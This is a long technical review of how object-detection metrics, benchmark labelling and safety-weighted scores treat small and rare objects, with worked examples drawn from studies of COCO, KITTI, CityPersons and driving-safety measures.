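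Tuning each class separately for class-averaged F1 has a different problem. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a program has learned nothing about a label, its expected F1 for that label is highest when it attaches the label to everything. For a label that belongs on 1% of documents, this gives an F1 of about 0.02, compared with 0 if the program never uses the label. Pooled F1, by contrast, is highest when the program never uses such a label, provided the label is rare enough. A detector tuned for class-averaged F1 could similarly cover images with boxes for its weakest class.

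### Giving misses more weight

F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable balance between misses and false positives:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

When β is 1, this is F1. When β is 2, the score is F2, and a miss adds as much to the denominator as four false positives. Adding a box then raises F2 on average if the box's chance of being correct is more than a fifth of the current F2. In the example with 900 large and 100 small objects, F2 is 0.85 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.88 at 0.2, so it favours the lower threshold, which finds more small objects.

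F2 still gives every missed object the same weight. In the example at the start of this section, pooled F2 is 0.94, the same as pooled F1, because the 180 missed rare objects are few compared with the 9,310 common ones the detector found.

The balance between precision and recall can matter a lot, as a test on pedestrians and cyclists shows. In *RAMS*, Khemani, Leri and colleagues (2026) describe a controller for small onboard computers that switches to a lighter detector when the processor is busy. They tested its three detectors on 1,500 images from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, containing 1,216 labelled pedestrians and cyclists. The F2 column below is calculated from the precision and recall they reported.

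| Detector | Input width | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 320 | 0.619 | 0.242 | 0.348 | 0.28 |
| YOLOv8s | 416 | 0.522 | 0.412 | 0.461 | 0.43 |
| YOLOv8m | 640 | 0.337 | 0.590 | 0.429 | 0.51 |

The 416-pixel detector has the highest F1, even though it misses 59% of the people and the 640-pixel detector misses 41%. By these figures, the 640-pixel detector finds about 216 more people and draws about 950 more false positives, so roughly 18% of its extra boxes are correct. That is below the 23% needed to raise F1 but well above the 9% needed to raise F2.

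Which detector is better depends on the consequences of a false positive. Four or five false alarms for each extra person detected would be unacceptable if every alarm made a car brake. In this system, a detection only keeps a heavier detector running for another half second, so false alarms do little harm.

The comparison is limited evidence about small objects. The detectors differ in network size as well as input width, and Khemani and colleagues don't split the results by object size, so the extra people may not all be distant. They also used a single confidence cut-off. A higher cut-off for YOLOv8m would remove many of its false positives and might raise its F1 above that of YOLOv8s.

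The choice of measure can also change how detectors of different designs rank. In *RipBench*, RT-DETR-l has a higher F2 than YOLO26-x (0.535 against 0.507) but a lower AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (0.448 against 0.479). With only 71 test videos, the uncertainty in F2 is much larger than the gap between the two detectors' F2 scores.

### Improvements that barely move the average

In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, Wang (2026) trained the YOLO11n detector to find six grape diseases at input widths of 640 and 960 pixels. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the images, so Wang repeated it five times at each width with different random seeds. The *p* column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if input width had no effect.

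| Score | 640 pixels | 960 pixels | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 50.8 | 50.6 | −0.2 | 0.731 |
| mAP at IoU 0.5 only | 82.5 | 83.7 | +1.2 | 0.055 |
| Small-object AP | 16.6 | 18.0 | +1.4 | 0.018 |
| Medium-object AP | 36.6 | 41.8 | +5.2 | 0.075 |
| Large-object AP | 58.7 | 58.1 | −0.6 | 0.367 |

The larger input did not improve mAP, but it raised small-object AP. The stored images were only 640×640, so this gain, like most of the gain on VisDrone, did not come from new detail.

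The evidence is suggestive but not strong. With five scores in the table, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a *p* below 0.01. Wang answers that small-object AP was the main target from the start, but earlier single runs on the same test images had already shown a gain in that score. The rise in the other overall score, mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, was also close to significant, so not every aggregate hid the change.

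Onal and Chen (2026), in *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video*, found a larger contrast between small-object and overall gains when detecting bees, bumblebees, hoverflies and moths. They combined a YOLO26m detector that runs on whole frames with a second one trained on enlarged tiles. Small-object AP rose from 0.367 to 0.405, while overall mAP rose only from 0.366 to 0.368.

The challenge's scoring server computes those two figures differently, using an IoU threshold of 0.5 for small-object AP and ten thresholds for the main mAP. At 0.5 alone, overall mAP still rose only from 0.546 to 0.549. Large-object AP fell from 0.811 to 0.795, which cancelled part of the gain. Onal and Chen trained each detector once, so the 0.002 change could easily be chance, and the small-object gain has no measured margin of error.

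### Is the class rare, or are its objects small?

Rare classes often consist mostly of small objects, so it is easy to mistake a problem with size for a problem with class, or the reverse. In the made-up test set below, most cars are large and most cyclists are small. Detector A finds 90% of large objects and 50% of small ones, regardless of class. Detector B finds 90% of cars and 50% of cyclists, regardless of size.

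| Group | Objects | Recall of detector A | Recall of detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cars | 980 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Small cars | 20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Large cyclists | 20 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Small cyclists | 80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All cars | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| All cyclists | 100 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| All large objects | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| All small objects | 100 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Everything | 1,100 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

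Someone who splits A's results only by class will think it has a problem with cyclists and may collect more pictures of them. If they split B's results only by size, they will think it has a problem with small objects and may switch to a larger input. The difference between A and B shows only in small cars and large cyclists, and the test set has just 20 of each, so one object changes the recall for its group by 5 points.

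In the grape study, neither rarity nor small size predicts which class does worst. Mosaic virus is the rarest disease, with 4.9% of the boxes, and has the highest AP (0.76). Black rot has the smallest boxes and the second-highest AP (0.57), perhaps because it is also the most common and its brown spots have sharp edges. Botrytis has the second-largest boxes and the lowest AP (0.35).

According to Wang, mosaic virus scores high because annotators mostly drew its boxes around whole leaves, while for the other diseases they boxed individual spots or patches. To test this, Wang shrank every mosaic box to the central quarter of its area, retrained the detector and scored it against the smaller boxes. The class was just as rare, but its AP fell from 0.76 to 0.46. AP for the other five classes changed no more than it does between random seeds. Box size therefore accounts for much of the high mosaic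 score, although the new boxes may also be harder to predict because their edges don't follow anything visible on the leaf.

Hoverflies are a weak class in the pollinator study, although they are not the rarest class and size is not their main problem. They have 1,753 training boxes, compared with 237 for bumblebees and 217 for moths, yet the best detector's AP was 0.154 for hoverflies, 0.435 for bumblebees and 0.498 for moths. It often drew an accurate box around a hoverfly but labelled it a bee, which looks similar. Onal and Chen added 3,506 enlarged crops of hoverflies to the training images of a smaller detector, but its AP for hoverflies stayed near 0.13, so adding more examples and magnifying them did not fix the confusion.

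In ROD, too, the rare classes are not the weak ones. All six detectors that Zandi and colleagues tested found every fire hydrant and every traffic barrel, although hydrants are the second-rarest class. The detectors found only 66% of dustbins on average, although dustbins have six times as many labels as hydrants. Zandi and colleagues point out that hydrants and barrels look much the same everywhere, while dustbins vary from city to city, but they did not separately test whether this explains the difference.

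### When one overall score is the better guide

Scores for small groups, such as COCO's nine toasters, are unreliable. Missing one of the 19 traffic barrels in ROD's test images would lower recall for that class by 5.3 points and average recall over the 25 classes by 0.2 points. Zandi and colleagues therefore interpret a recall of 1.000 for barrels as "no misses in 19".

Small-object scores also vary more between training runs. Across Wang's five runs at 640 pixels, the standard deviation was 1.2% of the mean for mAP and 4.8% for small-object AP. Estimates from only a few runs can be unreliable. The standard deviation of medium-object AP was 0.3 points after three runs but 2.5 points after five. The first pair of runs showed a small-object gain of 2.9 points from the larger input, twice the average over five pairs.

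A score for one object size can hide differences between detectors, just as an overall score can. Onal and Chen's best single detector, an RF-DETR with a 1,344-pixel input, has only slightly higher small-object AP than the combined YOLO system (0.410 against 0.405). Its overall mAP is much higher (0.405 against 0.368), mainly because it detects bumblebees far better.

Onal and Chen also built a system that took boxes from the detector that seemed best for each object size: the combined YOLO system for small objects, a 1,120-pixel RF-DETR for medium ones and the whole-frame YOLO for large ones. Its large-object AP matched the best available, but its overall mAP was 0.369, lower than the 0.379 of the RF-DETR alone.

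An overall score is often the sensible way to rank detectors, especially when the test set is small or there is time for only one training run. It is a fair guide if every object matters about equally, the test images have the same mix of classes and sizes as the images the detector will be used on, and no detector gains on one group by losing on another. These conditions may well hold for a fruit grower counting apples in an orchard, but not for a blind pedestrian, because high recall for cars does not help when the detector misses a dustbin on the pavement.

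## Re-annotation studies: small objects missing from the test labels

Precision and recall can be measured accurately only if every object in the test images is labelled. Annotators miss many objects, most of them small. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from four standard datasets (COCO, Pascal VOC, and the street-scene collections KITTI and Cityscapes) and compared the new labels with the originals.

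### Points, boxes and votes

Penquitt and colleagues paid for 5,000 hours of work by annotators in India and divided it into three simple tasks:

1. An annotator looks at an image for one class, such as "bird", and puts a point on every bird, including doubtful ones. Two more annotators see these points and add any that are missing.
2. One annotator draws a tight box around the object at each point, and another checks it.
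3. At least 11 annotators look at each box and choose a class or "can't solve". Their votes give the object a probability for each class.

Experts then removed duplicate boxes. An object entered the new ground truth if one class had a probability above 0.5. For the Cityscapes training images, annotators kept the original boxes and only added objects.

As a separate check, three experts searched 600 images from each dataset (500 for Cityscapes) for objects that either set of labels had missed. The last two columns show the results.

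| Dataset | Original labels | New labels | Increase | Missing from original | Missing from new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

If COCO's original labels cover 86.9% of the objects and the new ones 93.9%, the new set should be about 8% larger, but it is 40% larger. Crowd regions may explain the difference. Penquitt and colleagues labelled each member of a crowd separately and attribute much of the increase to this, but the experts may not have counted those members as missing from the original labels. Five classes that often appear in groups (people, books, carrots, chairs and apples) account for 78% of the net increase. The number of labelled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039. COCO's code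 ignores detections in crowd regions, so detecting many of these objects never counted as a false positive.

KITTI's 60% increase includes objects that its creators chose not to label, in areas of each image that they marked as "don't care" regions. Of the 22,710 objects that Penquitt and colleagues list as missing from KITTI, 71% lie in these regions. The other 6,650 equal about 17% of the original number of labels.

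### How small the missing objects are

Penquitt and colleagues call an object missing if its IoU with every original box is at most 0.1. They counted these objects in COCO at different minimum heights and class probabilities.

| Minimum height | Probability at least 0.5 | Probability at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16,219 | 11,855 |
| 25 pixels | 7,224 | 5,949 |
| 40 pixels | 3,182 | 2,685 |

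Together, the two filters reduce the count from 16,219 to 2,685. The height limit alone removes 80% of the missing objects, and the stricter probability threshold alone removes 27%. In KITTI, 92% of the missing objects outside the "don't care" regions are under 40 pixels high.

Small objects are common in COCO, so they would account for many of the gaps even if annotators missed objects at random. But only about 41% of the labelled objects in COCO's training images are small, which makes 80% hard to explain by chance. (The comparison is rough, because COCO defines size by area and not by height.)

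The new annotators overlooked small objects too. In COCO, 3,057 original boxes had no counterpart in the new labels. Most were small, and an expert review accepted two thirds of them as real objects. Adding the accepted objects for which annotators could agree on a class reduced the share of missing objects from 6.1% to 3.6%.

### Effects on precision and recall

A correct box on an unlabelled object counts as a false positive, so missing labels make precision come out too low. Recall covers only the objects that annotators noticed, so it comes out too high if those are the easier ones to detect.

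In a hypothetical test set, annotators labelled 60 of the 100 small objects. Detectors A and B each find 48 of the labelled objects and draw 6 boxes on empty background. A also finds 12 of the 40 unlabelled objects, and B finds 28.

| Detector and labels | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 60 labels | 48 | 18 | 12 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
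| A, all 100 | 60 | 6 | 40 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| B, 60 labels | 48 | 34 | 12 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| B, all 100 | 76 | 6 | 24 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Detector A's precision is 18 points too low and its recall 20 points too high, so the two errors nearly cancel out in F1. Detector B finds 16 more real objects than A but has a lower F1 when the labels are incomplete.

The false positives lower AP less if they have low confidence, as boxes on small objects often do. The inflated recall still raises AP, so AP for small objects can be too high even when many correct boxes count as errors.

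Real detectors do draw boxes on unlabelled objects. Penquitt and colleagues examined GroundingDINO's false positives on COCO, as judged by the original labels. Above the confidence threshold that worked best for finding label errors, 38% of these boxes pointed to a real label error, such as a missing object or a badly placed label. In KITTI, the share was 57%. Without a threshold, it was only about 2% in both datasets, so it makes sense to start with the most confident false positives when checking a test set this way.

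### Old and new scores compared

Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors on COCO with both sets of labels. For the new set, they used only objects with a class probability of at least 0.8.

| Detector | Overall AP, old → new | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 56.9 → 52.1 | 40.1 → 28.0 | 72.6 → 72.9 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 → 47.2 | 33.6 → 22.8 | 70.5 → 67.2 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 → 47.8 | 34.3 → 23.4 | 68.7 → 66.9 |
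| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 → 43.1 | 31.6 → 21.8 | 60.4 → 59.8 |
| YOLO-World | 44.5 → 43.8 | 28.9 → 21.3 | 57.2 → 60.2 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 → 28.6 | 11.0 → 7.2 | 48.0 → 47.3 |

Small-object AP fell by 4 to 12 points, while large-object AP changed by about 3 points at most. The gap between GroundingDINO's large-object and small-object AP grew from 32.5 points to 44.9. OWL-ViT's small-object AP fell by a third, but its overall AP hardly changed.

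Only part of this drop comes from objects that COCO's annotators overlooked. The code used to ignore members of crowds, but they are now separate targets. The new labels also have boxes but no masks, so if the scoring used box area instead of mask area, some thin objects moved from the small bin to the medium one.

On Cityscapes, the new labels raised small-object AP for all six detectors, with GroundingDINO's rising from 7.9 to 14.4. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that results improved on this dataset because some former false positives now match a labelled object and because the new ground truth leaves out doubtful objects. Incomplete labels can therefore make a detector look better or worse at finding small objects.

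The detectors' ranking changed less than their scores. On COCO, only two pairs switched order. YOLOv8-L overtook RT-DETR-L and YOLO-World overtook Faster R-CNN, each by less than a point. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings remain "largely stable" across the datasets, but on KITTI, GroundingDINO rose from fourth place to first, and RT-DETR-L, which had trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3.

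Small objects missing from the original labels can't be the main reason for the changes on KITTI, because the scores for large objects changed a lot too. RT-DETR-L's large-object AP fell from 80.2 to 44.4, while GroundingDINO's rose from 36.2 to 67.5. The old and new annotators may have drawn boxes or chosen classes differently. If so, RT-DETR-L would have learned habits from the original labels that lower its score on the new ones.

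### Minimum sizes in driving benchmarks

Some benchmarks leave small objects out on purpose. cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* defines three difficulty levels for KITTI. Objects must be at least 40 pixels high at the easy level and 25 at the moderate and hard levels, with further limits on how much of the object is hidden or cut off. Detections below the minimum size, or in "don't care" regions, do not count as false positives. KITTI ranks detectors by their results at the moderate level, so finding a car 20 pixels high does not affect a detector's rank.

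Pedestrian benchmarks often set a higher limit. The "reasonable" subset of the Caltech benchmark contains people at least 50 pixels high and at least 65% visible (*Coupled Network for Robust Pedestrian Detection with Gated Multi-Layer Feature Extraction*, 2019). The "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, which uses images from Cityscapes, has the same visibility limit and ignores anyone under 50 pixels high (*NMS by Representative Region*, 2020). A standing person 50 pixels high is roughly 20 pixels wide, so their box covers about 1,000 pixels. These subsets therefore leave out nearly everyone COCO would count as small.

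The main argument for a minimum height is that annotators can't label very small people reliably, so including them would add noise to the score. KITTI's rules mention a related problem, that about 2% of the boxes at the hard level "have not been recognized". But a minimum height also excludes from the main score the sizes at which detectors are weakest. *Pedestrian Detection* (2011), by the Caltech benchmark's creators, tested sixteen detectors at different scales and called the results "disappointing at low resolutions".

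*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) has a "reasonable" subset of people at least 40 pixels high and a separate "small" subset of people between 30 and 60 pixels high. Readers can therefore see how a detector does on smaller people without mixing them into the main score, though neither subset includes people under 30 pixels.

A published minimum size is easier to allow for than accidental gaps in the labels. Readers know which objects the score leaves out, and detectors don't lose precision for finding them.

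### When annotators disagree

Annotators also disagree about which small objects to label and where to draw the boxes. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, compared several people's labels for the same everyday photographs, historical documents and chest X-rays. Objects that only one person marked were systematically smaller than objects that two people agreed on. When two people marked the same object, their box sizes differed proportionally more if the object was small.

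KαLOS, their method for measuring agreement, first decides whether two boxes show the same object. It compares the overlaps between different people's boxes on the same image with overlaps between boxes from unrelated images, which can only be due to chance. The matching threshold is the overlap that is equally likely to come from a real match or from chance. For the everyday photographs, this was an IoU of 0.02 for small objects, 0.25 for medium ones and 0.51 for large ones. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst conclude that no single IoU threshold suits all sizes, because one strict enough for large objects rejects real matches between boxes around small ones.

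Two small boxes rarely overlap by chance, so even a slight overlap is good evidence that they mark the same object. The threshold of 0.02 is low for this reason, not because people's boxes around small objects barely overlap.

Prokhorov and Kalinin (2026), in *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport*, pair the boxes from two sets of labels so that the total penalty is as low as possible, without using a fixed IoU threshold. A pair's penalty is larger the worse its boxes fit each other, and each unpaired box adds a fixed penalty. They applied the method to face photographs in which two groups had labelled acne spots. The first group drew 18,983 boxes on 1,457 images, or 13 per image. The second group, which was told to mark more spots, drew 32,443 boxes on 1,204 of those images, or 27 per image.

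Agreement on the acne spots varied widely between images. For a set of historical documents with much larger objects, agreement was mostly close to the highest value possible given the numbers of boxes. This fits the idea that people disagree more about small objects, but the difference may also arise because paragraphs have clearer edges than skin blemishes.

Such disagreement limits the score a detector can reach. If a detector reproduced the second group's acne labels perfectly, and those labels included every spot the first group marked, its recall against the first group's labels would be 1. By the averages above, its precision would be only about 0.48, giving an F1 of 0.65.

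Random differences between annotators have a similar effect. If an annotator has a 50% chance of marking each of 100 faint objects, a detector that finds all 100 will have about 50 true positives and 50 false positives, for an F1 of about 0.67. No detector can do better on average, because nothing in the images shows which half the annotator marked. A second annotator who marks half of the objects at random would score about 0.50 against the first. A detector can therefore match one annotator's labels better than another annotator does, so agreement between annotators isn't a strict upper limit on a detector's score.

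Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst argue that contradictory labels already limit the best detectors' scores. Neither they nor Prokhorov and Kalinin estimate the highest possible AP for small objects, so it is unclear how far above RF-DETR's 47.5 a detector could score on COCO.

Small errors in label position also lower that limit, because IoU is the same whether the label or the detector's box is out of place. Labels that are randomly off by a pixel therefore lower even a perfect detector's AP on small objects, but hardly affect its AP on large ones.

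## Road imagery: when a small object matters for safety

Driving benchmarks that ignore people under 25, 40 or 50 pixels high leave out some who are far away and some who are close enough for the car to hit. How much a miss at those sizes matters depends on the person's distance and the car's speed.

### From pixels to stopping distance

If a camera's focal length is expressed in pixels, an upright object's height in the image is:

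height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height / distance

In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre pedestrian at 83 metres is about 20 pixels tall. A car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) needs roughly the same distance to stop. It covers 27.8 metres during a one-second reaction time and another 27.8² / (2 × 7) = 55 metres while braking at 7 m/s². If the detector misses the pedestrian at this size and detects them only when they are closer, braking may be too late to prevent a collision.

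The same assumptions give these heights at the stopping distance for other speeds and objects:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Adult, 1.7 m | Child, 1 m | Debris, 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 m | 128 pixels | 75 pixels | 15 pixels |
| 50 km/h | 28 m | 61 pixels | 36 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 83 m | 21 pixels | 12 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 130 km/h | 129 m | 13 pixels | 8 pixels | 2 pixels |

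In town, an adult at the stopping distance is usually a medium or large object by COCO's rule. On a fast road, where the stopping distance is longer, the same adult is small, and a piece of debris 20 centimetres high covers almost no pixels. A longer lens or a sensor with more pixels increases all these heights in the image, measured in pixels, in proportion.

Arbez, Matias and colleagues did a similar calculation for two real thermal cameras in *LYNRED Mobility Dataset* (2026), with focal lengths that work out at about 820 and 1,170 pixels. They read US rules as requiring an emergency braking system to avoid a collision from 62 mph (100 km/h), which they take to mean detecting people at 50 metres. At that distance, an adult is 29 pixels tall in the first camera and 41 in the second, and a one-metre child is 16 and 23. More than 35% of the people labelled in their test images are 29 pixels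 tall or less. Stopping within 50 metres leaves almost no time to react. With the one-second delay and braking rate used above, the system would have to detect the adult from farther away, at only 17 pixels tall in the first camera.

Size in the image is a poor guide to distance when objects differ in real height. An object 20 pixels tall could be an adult at 83 metres, a small child at 50 metres or a 20-centimetre piece of debris at 10 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h could stop in time for the adult or the child, but not for the debris. All three fall into COCO's "small" bin.

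### Distant misses and second chances

Most small objects in a road scene don't require braking. Many are on the pavement or in another lane, and the car gets more pictures of the rest as it approaches. At 100 km/h, a car that is 120 metres from a pedestrian will be 83 metres away 1.3 seconds later, and a camera recording 30 frames per second captures 40 frames in that time. If the detector had a 10% chance of finding the pedestrian in each frame, independent of the other frames, it would find the pedestrian at least once 98.5% of the time.

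Misses in consecutive frames are correlated, because whatever hides an object in one frame usually hides it in the next. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) examines a recorded drive in which a detector missed a car almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds.

A second camera can detect road users that the first one misses. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) describes a system for road crossings and measures recall as a continuous function of box area. It then simulates a detector that misses each road user at the rate measured for that size. In the simulation, adding a camera on the other side of the crossing raised the share of dangerous situations that were detected by 10 to 13 percentage points. This calculation also assumes that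 misses are independent, which is more plausible for two viewpoints than for consecutive frames, although darkness or rain would affect both cameras.

Finding an object later has a cost that Kaul and colleagues express as braking effort. For a stationary object at distance *R*, a car with speed *v* and reaction time *t* needs a deceleration of:

*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*))

A car travelling at 100 km/h, with an assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds, must brake at 5.2 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian 83 metres away. If the detector finds the pedestrian 1.3 seconds later, at 47 metres, the car must brake at 10 m/s², the assumed limit of emergency braking. By then the pedestrian has grown from 20 pixels to 36 in the image, but with any further delay the car could not stop in time.

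Kaul and colleagues applied such measures to the errors of three systems that use lidar (laser distance sensors), one of which also uses cameras. On two collections of recorded drives, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the study's thresholds for a critical error. In one collection, about 90% of the missed cars above the threshold were off the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. By these figures, about 2 in every 100 missed cars both required hard braking and were near the path. The study covers only cars and trucks, so the share could be quite different for pedestrians, who can change direction suddenly.

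#### Near and far pedestrians

In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluation should concentrate on people close to the car. They calculated that a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road needs 22 metres to stop, including safety margins. At that distance, a pedestrian in the CityPersons images is about 190 pixels tall. They called clearly visible people of at least this height "foreground" and smaller ones "background".

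They trained four detector designs 11 times each and measured the log-average miss rate, a standard pedestrian detection score for which lower is better. It is the geometric mean of the shares of people missed at nine confidence thresholds, which allow between 0.01 and 1 false positive per image.

| Design | "Reasonable" subset | Foreground | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 12.4% |
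| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 11.2% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% |

All four designs miss background pedestrians more than twice as often as foreground ones. The usual benchmark score, in the first column, closely follows the background results because the images contain 1,269 background pedestrians and only 348 foreground ones. FPN-ResNet-50 has the worst benchmark score but the second-best foreground score. However, the foreground differences are mostly within the uncertainty between training runs.

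Pose, as well as distance, can make people hard to detect. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares miss rates for pedestrians in different poses. The poses with higher miss rates still had higher rates when the test excluded everyone under 110 pixels tall.

The line between foreground and background also depends on speed. At 100 km/h, the formula that Feifel and colleagues use gives a stopping distance of 150 metres, and a pedestrian that far away would be about 28 pixels tall in the same camera. Their 190-pixel limit makes sense for slow city driving, but on a fast road it would exclude pedestrians over most of the stopping distance.

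### Scores weighted by danger

One simple way to make a score reflect safety is to use recall instead of mAP. Zandi and colleagues do this for pedestrian warnings, because even a loosely placed box can trigger an alert. But recall still gives a distant parked car the same weight as a cyclist in front of the vehicle. Two measures from the University of Tübingen are meant to correct this.

#### The perception safety score

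Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe a score that they first presented in 2020. For detection in single images, it starts with:

*S* = (MODA + MODP) / 2

MODA = 1 − (missed objects + false positives) / real objects

MODP is the average IoU of the matched objects, adjusted to penalise loose boxes more when an object is close. The score then falls if the detector misses an object that comes within a calculated safety distance of the car. The most serious of these misses multiplies the score by 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it would risk minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries, and 0 if it would probably kill someone. Late detection lowers the score further. For systems that also track objects over time, the final score is a weighted average of a detection score and a tracking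 score.

In one street scene from KITTI, a detector found five of nine objects and drew no false boxes. Its precision was 1.00, its recall 0.56 and its F1 therefore 0.71. One of the four missed objects was a cyclist on a collision course, so the safety score was 0. F1 would have been the same if all four had been parked cars. (Volk and colleagues raised the speeds in this recording to create the collision course.)

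They also compared three detectors on longer KITTI recordings and in virtual scenes of a motorway, a crossing and a country road. These are the results for three of the four settings:

| Detector | KITTI: mAP | KITTI: safety | Motorway: mAP | Motorway: safety | Country road: mAP | Country road: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
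| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

On KITTI, Faster R-CNN has a much higher mAP than YOLOv3 but a slightly lower safety score. Volk and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector missed dangerous objects or placed their boxes badly, but false positives could explain much of the low score. Faster R-CNN and RRC both have a recall of 0.73, but Faster R-CNN has a precision of 0.58 and RRC has 0.86. Because the safety score uses MODA, which penalizes false positives, that difference in precision alone would lower Faster R-CNN's score by about 0.2, close to the 0.23 gap between the two detectors.

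On the country road, RRC found only 14% of the objects but still got a safety score of 0.79, which counts as "very good", because the object it usually missed was too far away to matter. The formula above could give at most 0.57 at that recall, so the program apparently also leaves irrelevant objects out of the count. That is reasonable only if the rule for relevance is right.

#### EPSM

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, propose a score that gives every object a criticality *C* and a severity *I*, both between 0 and 1. Criticality depends mainly on *T*, the time to collision in seconds:

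*C* = 1 / (1 + e^(3(*T* − 2.5)))

This gives 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four. Further rules cover near misses and vehicles behind the car, and pedestrians within about 5 or 6 metres always get a criticality of 1. Severity estimates how badly a collision would injure someone. A missed object has the weight *w* = *C* × *I*, and a detected one has a weight of 0. With the most dangerous miss first, the object score is:

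*S*_obj = 1 − (16*w*₀ + 4*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …) / (16*C*₀ + 4*C*₁ + *C*₂ + …)

The full measure combines this with a score for lane detection:

*S* = 1 − (((1 − *S*_obj)⁵ + (1 − *S*_lane)⁵) / 2)^(1/5)

The fifth power keeps the result close to the worse of the two scores. A final step adds a small bonus or penalty, for example when the detected lane leads towards a missed object.

In a made-up scene, a detector finds nine of ten objects and draws no false boxes, so its F1 is 0.95. If the missed object is a car one second from a severe collision (*C* = 0.99, *I* = 0.9) and the other nine have a criticality of 0.1, the object score is 0.16. If the detector instead finds that car and misses one of the others, whose severity is 0.2, the object score is 0.95.

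Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 simulated crashes totaling 4,995 frames. In one crash, the system misses a car that approaches from the left and causes the collision. As the car gets closer, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Across all the crashes, F1 averages 0.97 and the object score averages 0.70.

These examples show that F1 can stay high while a dangerous object goes undetected, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. The detections came from a statistical model of a lidar sensor, not from a real detector, and the missed car was not small. Neither safety measure uses an object's size in pixels.

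The severity formula can also give strange results. For pedestrians, EPSM estimates the probability of death or serious injury from the impact speed *V*, apparently in km/h, and the person's age *A*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(2.9893 − 0.0013*V*² − 0.0286*A*))

For a nine-year-old hit at 30 km/h, this gives a probability of 17%. EPSM converts any probability below 50% to a severity below 0.4, in this case 0.14. If the child is the only missed object, the object score can't fall below 0.86, even when the child is right in front of the car. On EPSM's scale, a score that high means "very good, high probability of safe status".

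Deciding which pedestrians are in danger is also difficult. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual rules on simulated traffic. A rule based on time to collision identified only 3% of the critical pedestrians, because it assumes that people keep walking in the same direction. Safety distances of the kind that Volk and colleagues use identified 28%, and a new rule for pedestrians identified 45%. The test favored the new rule, because both the rule and the test's labels are based on where a pedestrian could walk next. Even so, a score built on any of these rules would count more than half of the critical pedestrians as not in danger.

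### Predicting when a detector will miss someone

All these scores require ground truth, which a car on the road doesn't have. A detector's output doesn't include the objects it missed, so systems that react to that output are limited too. For example, the controller by Khemani and colleagues keeps a heavier detector running only after the current one has found a person.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a second program to predict whether YOLOv8 has missed anyone in an image. The program turns YOLOv8's internal feature maps and the output of DINO, a general-purpose image network, into two lists of 64 numbers each. It learns to make the lists similar when YOLOv8 has found everyone and different when it has missed someone. If the lists differ too much, the program rejects the image as unsafe.

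In 2,693 COCO photographs with people, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues set the program to wrongly reject about 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. In the images the program accepted, YOLOv8 had found 84.5% of the people. With the best of the simpler methods they compared, that figure was 69.1%.

Recall is higher because images where YOLOv8 did badly were left out, not because it found more people. A car can't leave out part of a road, so it would have to slow down or rely on another sensor whenever the program rejected an image.

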